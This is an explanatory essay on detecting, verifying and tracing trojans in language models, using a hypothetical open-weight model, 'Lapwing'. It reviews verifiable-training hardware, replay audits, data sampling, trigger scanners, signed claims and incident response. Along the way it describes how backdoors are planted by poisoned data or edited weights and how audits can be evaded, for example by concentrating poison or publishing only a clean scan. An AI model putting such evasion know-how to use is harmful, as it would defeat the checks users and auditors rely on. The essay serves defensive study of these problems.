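Signatures don't reveal a trojan that was in Lapwing before the developer signed it, and ordinary provenance records offer little protection against a dishonest developer. Some researchers hope to solve these problems with better evidence about training. If nobody could falsify the training record, and outsiders could repeat the training, read the data and test the result, a trojan would be harder to hide.

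Mithril Security, the company behind PoisonGPT, built a tool on this idea. Millet writes in *AICert v1.0* that linking a model's weights to its data and code makes it harder to plant a trojan. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* adds that publishing the code and data isn't enough, because an auditor can't be sure that a given set of weights came from them.

### Hardware that signs a record of the run

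A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a computation and signs a statement of what ran. Someone who controls the rest of the machine, including its operating system, shouldn't be able to change the computation or forge the statement.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used Intel's SGX hardware to train models this way. For Lapwing, the process would be:

1. The hardware computes a digest of the training program as it loads the program into protected memory.
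2. The program computes digests of the dataset and settings while reading them into the same memory, so nobody can swap the files between the hashing and the training.
3. The program trains the model and computes a digest of the weights.
4. The hardware signs a statement with all these digests.

The user then checks that the signing key traces back to Intel and that the program's digest belongs to a training program they recognise. A developer who trained on trigger examples could no longer present a signed statement listing only clean data. But in Sharif's proposed chain of statements, the developer signs each claim and could lie.

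Laminator added at most 0.32% to the training time, but the models had between about 12,000 and 14.7 million weights, and Lapwing has 7 billion. SGX runs on the main processor, without a graphics processor to speed up training, and training a text model with 2 million weights took 59 hours. The 0.32% also leaves out the slowdown from the isolation itself, because the job used for comparison already ran in protected memory.

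Newer hardware can handle larger models. Intel's TDX protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer), and NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor can sign a statement of its own state. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combined the two to fine-tune three language models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights. Keeping the records added no more than 2.27% to the fine-tuning time, again compared with a machine that was already using TDX.

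Large datasets needed a different method because they don't fit in protected memory. If the program hashed the whole dataset first, someone who controlled the disk could alter a document before training used it. The program therefore hashes each document as it reads it, together with the document's position in the dataset. It combines the results in a way that doesn't depend on the reading order, because training usually shuffles the data. This method added 5.61% overhead when the researchers trained a model with 124 million weights from scratch. They used a single graphics processor and left training across many machines, which large models need, for future work.

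*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) also uses TDX, but focuses on linking the signed records of a model's history into a chain, much as Sharif proposes. It stores the records in a log adapted from Sigstore's. The prototype did not cover computation on GPUs, which the researchers list as a difficulty.

Mithril's AICert relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), which stores and can sign digests of the software a machine loads from startup onwards. Unlike a secure enclave, a TPM doesn't isolate that software from whoever operates the machine, though Millet describes the design as based on secure enclaves. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, users therefore have to trust the cloud provider, which supplies a virtual TPM.

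*AIBoMGen* does not use special hardware. Its developers at Ghent University made the training platform the trusted party. Users can upload data, a base model and settings, but not their own code, which stops them from interfering with the record from inside the training job. This restriction also limits them to approved kinds of training, currently fairly simple models built with the TensorFlow library.

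| System | What the user has to trust | Models tried | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Intel SGX | 12,290 to 14.7 million weights | Up to 0.32% of training |
| Atlas | Intel TDX | BERT, and search-ranking models built on bases of about 2 billion weights | Under 8% of training, in preliminary tests |
| PAL\*M | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | Training: 124 million weights. Fine-tuning: up to 8 billion | Up to 5.61% and 2.27% |
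| AICert | The cloud provider and its virtual TPM | Fine-tuning only, no sizes given | No figures given |
| AIBoMGen | The platform's operator | Small image and table models | Under 0.4 seconds per job |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the systems did different work on different machines. They do suggest that writing the record adds little overhead. It is harder to extend the protection to training runs that use thousands of processors.

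### What an accurate record leaves open

The main limit, as Mithril states, is that AICert "can only certify that a specific piece of code was executed on some ...", and someone else has to examine the code and data. Even if the hospital version of Lapwing came with a signed hardware record and no one had lied, it could still have a trojan for the same reasons as a model with ordinary provenance.

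*AIBoMGen* acknowledges that poisoned but valid data would evade its checks, and a base model with a trojan would be listed under its correct digest. Protected hardware would also run a line of code that adds trigger examples just as it would any other line.

An AICert certificate establishes which dataset the developer used, but someone still has to search that dataset for copyrighted or biased data. Millet therefore overstates what AICert does in writing that it lets providers prove that their models weren't trained on such data.

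The record would help against one of the attacks that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, in which a dishonest trainer replaces the random starting numbers with ones that have a hidden pattern. If the recorded program generates the numbers itself, the trainer can't substitute others without changing the program's digest. Someone still has to check how the program generates them.

The hardware can also be attacked. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who extract its signing keys could undermine the statements, and past attacks on SGX have extracted such keys. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as a device attached to the memory connections. That exclusion matters if the developer is the suspect, because it could carry out such an attack on machines in its own building. Training on a rented machine would move the hardware out of the developer's reach, but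 the user would then depend on the cloud company to keep it secure.

### Re-running the training

An auditor who doesn't trust the hardware could repeat the training and compare the weights. But *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs with different random starting numbers produce different and equally valid weights, so there is no single correct result to check against. Repeating a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, should give nearly the same result, though *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that it may not match exactly on different hardware.

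In proof-of-learning, an early proposal, the developer saves checkpoints during training. A verifier then repeats some of the training between checkpoints and accepts results that nearly match the saved ones. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, identified weaknesses that let someone fake these records. They concluded that nobody could make the check provably robust without a better understanding of how training works.

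*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) takes a statistical approach. A model temporarily remembers the data it has just seen, so a verifier can test the checkpoints for traces of the declared data. But according to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), this method rarely catches extra data that the developer left off the list, which is the case that matters most for trojans. A model can remember all its declared documents and a few hundred poisoned ones as well.

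*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes an attempt to make repeated training runs match exactly. The trainer gives the auditor extra information that removes the effects of rounding differences between graphics processors. The auditor trains the model again and stores digests of the weights along the way. If the final weights differ, the two sides compare digests from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on. In a run of 80,000 steps, 17 comparisons are enough to find the step where the two runs diverged. The auditor still has to train the model a second time.

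Fine-tuning is easier to replay than pretraining. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replays of all 2,100 fine-tuning steps it tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Lapwing falls within that size range, though 2,100 steps is a small fraction of a long pretraining run.

#### A model that anyone can audit

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), at the company Gensyn, went furthest in *OPEN-1B*, training a model with 1.61 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step and get identical bits. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every kind of processor. When it multiplies and then adds, it always rounds after each operation. It computes random numbers from a seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how many processors share the work. The training documents also come in the same order however many machines take part.

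Gensyn published the pretraining data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a digest for every step. If the developer had secretly added poisoned documents to a batch, replaying that step with the published data would give different weights.

Training took 27.8 days on 48 H100 processors, about five times as long as it would have taken with standard software. Partly for this reason, the model was trained on a tenth as much text as a comparable open model and does worse on benchmarks. At the speed that Gensyn measured, an auditor with one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and more than two years to repeat the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to certify different steps, and the guarantee covers the whole run only if they eventually certify every step.

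#### Checking a random sample

Liu and Sharma's method replays a random 1% of the updates during training. For every update, it records fingerprints of the weights before and after, along with a digest of the data. It then repeats the chosen updates and checks that each gives the recorded result. On models with up to 2 billion weights, training with these checks took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training.

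The chance of catching an attacker depends on how many updates they altered. If each update has a 1% chance of being checked, the probability that *k* altered updates all escape checking is 0.99 to the power *k*. An attacker who spread 500 poisoned documents over 500 updates would escape about 0.7% of the time. If all 500 went into a single update, the chance of escape would be 99%, although such concentrated poison might not produce a working trojan. Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly in their tests, where the method caught nearly every attack large enough to matter.

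Their practical version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and they assume the trainer can't alter or imitate it. A purely cryptographic proof would avoid that assumption, but such proofs are still far too slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes for one training iteration of a small image model.

Replaying training, in full or in samples, catches data that the developer didn't declare. It doesn't detect poison in the declared data, because a faithful re-run would reproduce the trojan exactly.

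### Publishing the training data

Publishing the whole training set, as Gensyn did, lets outsiders look for that remaining poison. They can search for pages from a site attackers are known to have used, or for an odd phrase that keeps appearing before the same command. They can keep searching for years after the release. Replay makes the search more useful because it shows that the published documents are the ones the model was trained on.

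Reading all the training data is not feasible. OPEN-1B was trained on about 400 billion tokens, or very roughly 300 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 2,000 years of nonstop reading.

Whether an auditor could find poison by sampling the training data depends on how much the attacker needs. Souly and colleagues poisoned about one document in 620,000 in the training data for their largest models. An auditor who read 10,000 random documents would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to read nearly 1.9 million for a 95% chance. The trojans that Hu and colleagues carried through to working agents needed far more poison. At their main rate of one document in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document.

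The auditor must then recognise the document as poison. Gibberish after a strange string is easy to spot, and software can search for it, but an ordinary-looking request followed by a plausible command is harder to spot. In the experiments by Draganov and colleagues, the documents had no visible connection with the trait they passed on, so a reader or a filter would have had little to find.

Donaghy and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that an audit makes someone "absolutely certain which biases may be present". The auditor can be certain which documents the model was trained on, but has to work out separately how they affected it. Still, open data with exact replay is the strongest evidence available about training, and it would expose a developer who poisoned a model with undisclosed text. Few developers will provide it for data with personal or licensed content, such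 as Lapwing's medical conversations.

### Looking for trojans in the finished weights

Testing a model doesn't require reconstructing its history, but ordinary benchmarks rarely contain a trojan's trigger. The Future of Life Institute also warns that a provider can design a model to do well on particular tests and behave differently in use. A trojan scanner has to detect signs of a trigger that the tester doesn't know.

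A scanner that Microsoft described in February 2026 tries to recover a trojan's trigger from the model itself. Models that have learned a trojan from poisoned examples tend to memorise some of those examples. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers from its chat template, which often makes the model repeat fragments of its training data, and then searches those fragments for short strings that might be triggers.

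The scanner then tests each string in ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the model's answers much less varied. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others, so that the trigger's tokens draw mostly on each other and little on the rest of the prompt. The scanner ranks the strings by how strongly they show these signs. It needs the model's weights, but not a clean copy of the model or advance knowledge of the trigger.

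Microsoft researchers planted trojans in versions of Phi-4, Llama 3, Gemma and other models, with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 trojans (88%) that made a model give a fixed reply, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For trojans that made a model write insecure code, it recovered working triggers in most cases.

These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a better than 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A hub with 3 million models would need a far lower rate, since even 1% would mean about 30,000 false alarms.

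Microsoft says that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output, and warns against relying on it to find every kind of trojan. It may also miss trojans made without training examples, because a publisher who edited the weights directly, as in PoisonGPT, might leave no poisoned text for the model to repeat. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some kinds of model can contain trojans that no practical test could find.

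How much a clean result lowers the risk depends on these gaps. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10 in 1,000 models like Lapwing have a trojan from before release. If the scanner caught 88% of them, the risk for a model that passed would be about 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows what share of trojans are of a kind the scanner always misses, but if it were half, and the scanner caught 88% of the rest, the risk would be nearly 6 in 1,000.

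### Signing a test result

A tester can sign a test result as what CoSAI calls a property claim. The signature shows who ran the test, but it doesn't make the test better at finding trojans.

Trusted hardware can reduce the need to trust the tester. Duddu and colleagues ran accuracy tests inside SGX and had the hardware sign the score along with the digests of the model and the test data, which added less than 0.4% to the running time. Chantasantitam and colleagues did the same for language models with up to 8 billion weights, with an overhead of 0.1% to 11%. Duddu and colleagues argue that their system can attest any property a Python program can measure. That should include the result of a trojan scan, though neither team tried one. The signed statement would show that a particular version of the scanner ran on Lapwing's exact weights and found nothing.

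A dishonest developer could still run five scanners and publish only the one clean result, with a valid signature. An independent tester who commits to a method beforehand and publishes every result would prevent this.

The claim also applies only to the files whose digests are in the report. A scan of Lapwing's full-precision weights doesn't cover the hobbyist's quantised copy. It covers a trojan in the chat template only if the tester ran the model with that template and included the template's digest in the report.

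A justified claim that a tester found no trojan in the hospital version of Lapwing would therefore have to include at least the following (the laboratory and the details of the scan are invented):

- **Tester:** Northgate Laboratory, which the developer paid but which chose the method itself.
- **Model:** the weights file whose SHA-256 digest begins 9c07e1 and the chat template whose digest begins 5b20fa. The claim covers no quantised copies.
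- **Method:** version 1.3 of a named scanner, with its settings and the date of the scan.
- **Kinds of trojan covered:** those that someone taught the model through poisoned examples and that give a fixed reply to a short phrase. The scan may miss trojans with varied outputs or ones that someone made by editing the weights.
- **Error rates:** in tests on models with up to 14 billion weights, the scanner missed 5 of 41 planted trojans and flagged none of 13 clean models.

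## What a known publisher and a recorded history are worth after a trojan is found

Supporters of signing have a stronger reply to the trojan objection, which is that the evidence is useful after somebody finds a trojan. Users can then tell who signed the model, which of their systems contain it and which other models people built from it, and they can stop trusting the signer. Nesbitt (2026) makes a similar argument for ordinary software in *Signing is for the bad days*. Nesbitt concedes that when nothing has gone wrong, a signature has few visible effects beyond a little extra computing time and a few lines of configuration.

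Most of Nesbitt's examples are attacks that a signature check would block, such as a file swapped on a mirror. If a trojan was in the model before the developer signed it, the check passes, so the records help only with the clean-up.

### A trojan in a signed base model

Suppose a researcher finds that the original Lapwing leaves drug allergies out of a clinical note whenever the note contains a certain phrase. She publishes the phrase and the digest of the weights, which begins 41b8c2. A hospital group with forty AI tools has to work out whether it is affected.

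Its staff first look for the file by computing the digest of every model file on their servers, in caches and in internal stores, and comparing it with the published one. KIberblick recommends this for the malware that Düzgün found, because it also catches renamed files. Without a published digest, the staff would have to search by name, which would miss renamed copies and flag clean releases of Lapwing. One digest may not be enough, because in the main campaign that Düzgün describes, early downloads already contained the malware but wouldn't match the digest of the later version.

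Next the staff check the developer's signature on the file. If the signature is valid, the trojan was there when the developer signed, and everyone who downloaded that release has it. If the check fails, somebody altered this copy later, and the danger may be limited to people who got it from the same place. If the developer never signed Lapwing, the staff need a copy they know to be original, or they have to rely on the developer's account of what it released.

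To find the tools that contain Lapwing, they search the vendors' AI BOMs for the digest. Nesbitt mentions GUAC, a program that combines bills of materials and signed statements into a graph that people can query for affected systems. They have to ask any vendor that supplied no list, and an incomplete list can make an affected tool look safe. A quantised copy has a different digest, so the search finds it only if the list also names the original as its base.

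The staff then trace the fine-tuned descendants. The hospital version lists Lapwing as its base model, a vendor may have fine-tuned that version for cardiology, and a hobbyist may have quantised the result. Each link depends on a different publisher's AI BOM or on a provenance record from the training platform. If one publisher leaves out its base model, the staff miss that publisher's model and everything built on it. If each of the three publishers independently had an 80% chance of recording its base model, the chain would be intact about half the time.

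A model descended from the trojaned one may not have kept the trojan, but now that the trigger phrase is public, the staff can test for it by typing the phrase in. This test also works on copies with no known history, so the records mostly help the staff decide which models to test first. A few clean answers don't rule the trojan out. In the *MetaBackdoor* experiment, a trojan still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning, and at that rate five independent tries would all miss it about 8% of the time.

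### Rejecting a version or a signer

The hospital can now set its software to reject the file. Sigstore suggests that a small organisation might require signatures from one fixed party and keep a blocklist of revoked files. The organisation needs the blocklist because the developer's signature on the bad release stays valid even after the certificate expires. Sigstore uses short-lived certificates to avoid having to revoke them.

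Users also have to hear about the withdrawal. Nesbitt describes The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing software safely. A repository using TUF publishes a signed list of its files and a signed statement that the list is up to date. The statement expires quickly, so a user's software can detect when someone keeps serving it an old list. The signature file beside a model has no such mechanism. A hub that used TUF could drop the bad Lapwing from its list, and users' software would stop accepting it as a current release, but copies already on people's disks would remain.

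A blocklist of digests is easy to evade, because changing one byte gives the file a new digest. Rejecting everything from a signer is harder to evade but may also block good models. The sensible choice depends on how the trojan got in.

| How the trojan got in | What the records could show | What to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered a copy after release | The signature check fails | That copy |
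| A thief used the developer's signing login | The log has a signing that the developer doesn't recognise | Everything signed while the thief had access |
| Someone poisoned a dataset | The AI BOM or provenance names the dataset | Models trained on it, and their descendants |
| The developer planted it | Possibly the same records as for a poisoned dataset | All of the developer's models |

The log's timestamps are most useful after someone steals the developer's login. If the developer can say when the theft happened, users can keep trusting releases logged before then. With a long-lived key and no trusted timestamps, a thief could backdate a signature, and users might have to reject everything the key ever signed.

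### Records in a real investigation

Investigators used records like these in December 2024, after an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python library for image-recognition models. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the log and the attestations showed that the first malicious versions had come through the project's normal release process. That ruled out a stolen upload token, so the malicious code had either been in the source repository or entered during the build. It had come through the build cache.

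The second round had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository. The attacker had used an old upload token that the project had never revoked. The missing records were a clue only because the project normally produced them.

The records helped the investigators more than the users. PyPI noted that provenance would protect users better once installation tools started to check whether it was missing. A trojan in a model would be harder to trace than one in a software package, because investigators who knew which training job had produced the model would still have to find the cause in the data.

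### Watching the log for unexpected signings

A publisher can learn of a stolen login from Sigstore's public log, without waiting for a victim to report it. A thief who signs as release@lapwing.example through Sigstore has to leave an entry in that log, because users' software should reject a signature that isn't there.

Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* explains how a publisher can watch for such entries. Lapwing's developer gives the monitoring program the address it signs with and schedules the program to run every hour. The program scans new entries for that address and reports any match by email or as a GitHub issue. The developer checks each report against its list of releases. If it signed nothing that day, someone else has used its identity, and the entries help establish when the break-in began.

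The thief can't erase the evidence because the log is append-only. Each time the monitor runs, it saves the log's signed top digest, which it uses on the next run to check that nobody has removed or altered an entry. The developer can't remove entries either, even for a model it regrets signing.

Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that the log loses much of its value if nobody monitors it. Trail of Bits has been preparing a monitor for production use, and the next step it describes is a hosted service that would alert subscribers. Sigstore's *Rekor* describes identity monitoring as a work in progress that covers only some kinds of identity and log entry. Lapwing's developer should therefore sign a test model and confirm that an alert arrives. A publisher that signs with its own certificate and doesn't use the log has no log entries to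 monitor.

Hourly checks are also slow compared with some attacks. The TanStack attacker finished publishing in about six minutes, while an hourly monitor would take half an hour on average to report a new entry. That is still much better than having no monitor, when a quiet replacement of a model might go unnoticed for months.

Sigstore claims that logging and monitoring model signatures prevents a rogue insider from passing off new models as the company's own. An insider with access to the signing login can still do so, but the release will appear in the public log. If the insider instead puts a trojan into a model the company is about to sign, the log will show only the expected signing, and monitoring will find nothing unusual.

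Google argues that anyone can use the log to audit signatures on malicious files. But the log holds a model's digest, not the model itself, so an auditor needs a copy of the file and a way to recognise the trojan in it.

### How projects use models with known warnings

All of this assumes that people act on a warning. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, an October study, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had publicly flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in open-source code, with 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories.

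Most of these flags concern unsafe files, such as pickle files, and are not evidence of a trojan in the weights. Of the 289 models whose flags the researchers looked up for a closer analysis, 237 were flagged for unsafe loading and 59 for unsafe operations at run time, some for both. None was flagged for a trojan. A flag isn't proof of malice either, since the most frequently referenced model was one that Hugging Face uses for its own tests.

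The study is still useful evidence about how warnings spread. Nguyen and colleagues traced descendants of the flagged models through the tags in which publishers name a base model, and found 419 fine-tuned models built on 136 of them. The true number is probably higher because the tags are voluntary. One flagged sentiment classifier had 24 descendants. Only four of them had moved to the safer safetensors format, and most had not been scanned.

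The team studied how developers load flagged models in 1,156 Python files, excluding tests. They converted the code into graphs of how the model's name passes from one operation to the next, then searched the graphs for recurring patterns. None of these patterns included a digest check or any other check of provenance. When the code did have a condition before loading, the condition served a practical purpose, such as choosing which model to use or checking whether a copy was already on the disk.

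A check that only a few projects use might not show up as a recurring pattern, and a company could verify its models outside the Python code. A model's name in a file also doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. But of the 554 places the researchers examined where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could matter, 553 met the conditions for the flagged weakness.

If a researcher reported a trojan in Lapwing tomorrow, many projects would probably keep loading the model by name. Nguyen and colleagues point out that ordinary software has tools that alert developers when a library they use has a known flaw, but no comparable tool warns them when they load a flagged model. They suggest adding a warning or an approval step to the download functions that many AI frameworks share. Those functions would also be a good place to enforce a blocklist or check a signature, because one change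 would reach many projects.

### Whether the threat of exposure deters anyone

Advocates also hope that having its name on a model will deter a publisher from planting a trojan in it. CoSAI expects producers with better security to earn more trust and a larger share of the market, and proposes that users trust a signer less after it makes a false claim.

The threat of exposure works only if somebody finds the trojan, traces it to the publisher and persuades others that the publisher meant to put it there. Suppose the chances of these are 10%, 70% and 20% (all invented). The publisher would then face the consequences 1.4% of the time. A signature might raise the chance of tracing the trojan to nearly 100%, which would bring the overall chance to about 2%. A publisher would still gain on average if the trojan were worth more to it than a fiftieth of what it would lose through exposure. Better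 trojan scanners would deter publishers more than better signatures would, because the 10% chance of finding the trojan has more room to rise.

Showing intent may be the hardest part. SLSA (2026) explains that the malicious TanStack packages had attestations indistinguishable from those on legitimate ones, although the project's maintainers were victims. A dishonest publisher could point to cases like this and blame a thief, an insider or poisoned data. The records can weaken some of these excuses. If Lapwing's developer was watching the log and reported no unexpected signing, they would find it harder to blame a stolen login months later. Poisoned data is a better excuse, particularly if outsiders can't examine the dataset.

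Exposure also matters only to someone with a reputation to lose. According to KIberblick, the account behind the main campaign that Düzgün found was new and had already created twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting. Its owner could have signed every file. If users had then stopped trusting that identity, the owner would have lost little more than the time it takes to open another account.

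The reply is weakest for a user who fears the publisher itself. If a hospital suspects that Lapwing's developer works for a hostile government, a valid signature confirms that the file came from that developer. The hospital can then avoid the developer's models and any models that declare they were built from them. If it runs Lapwing anyway, it may learn whom to blame only after a trojan has been used, and a publisher that wanted one set of patient records may not need anyone's trust afterwards.
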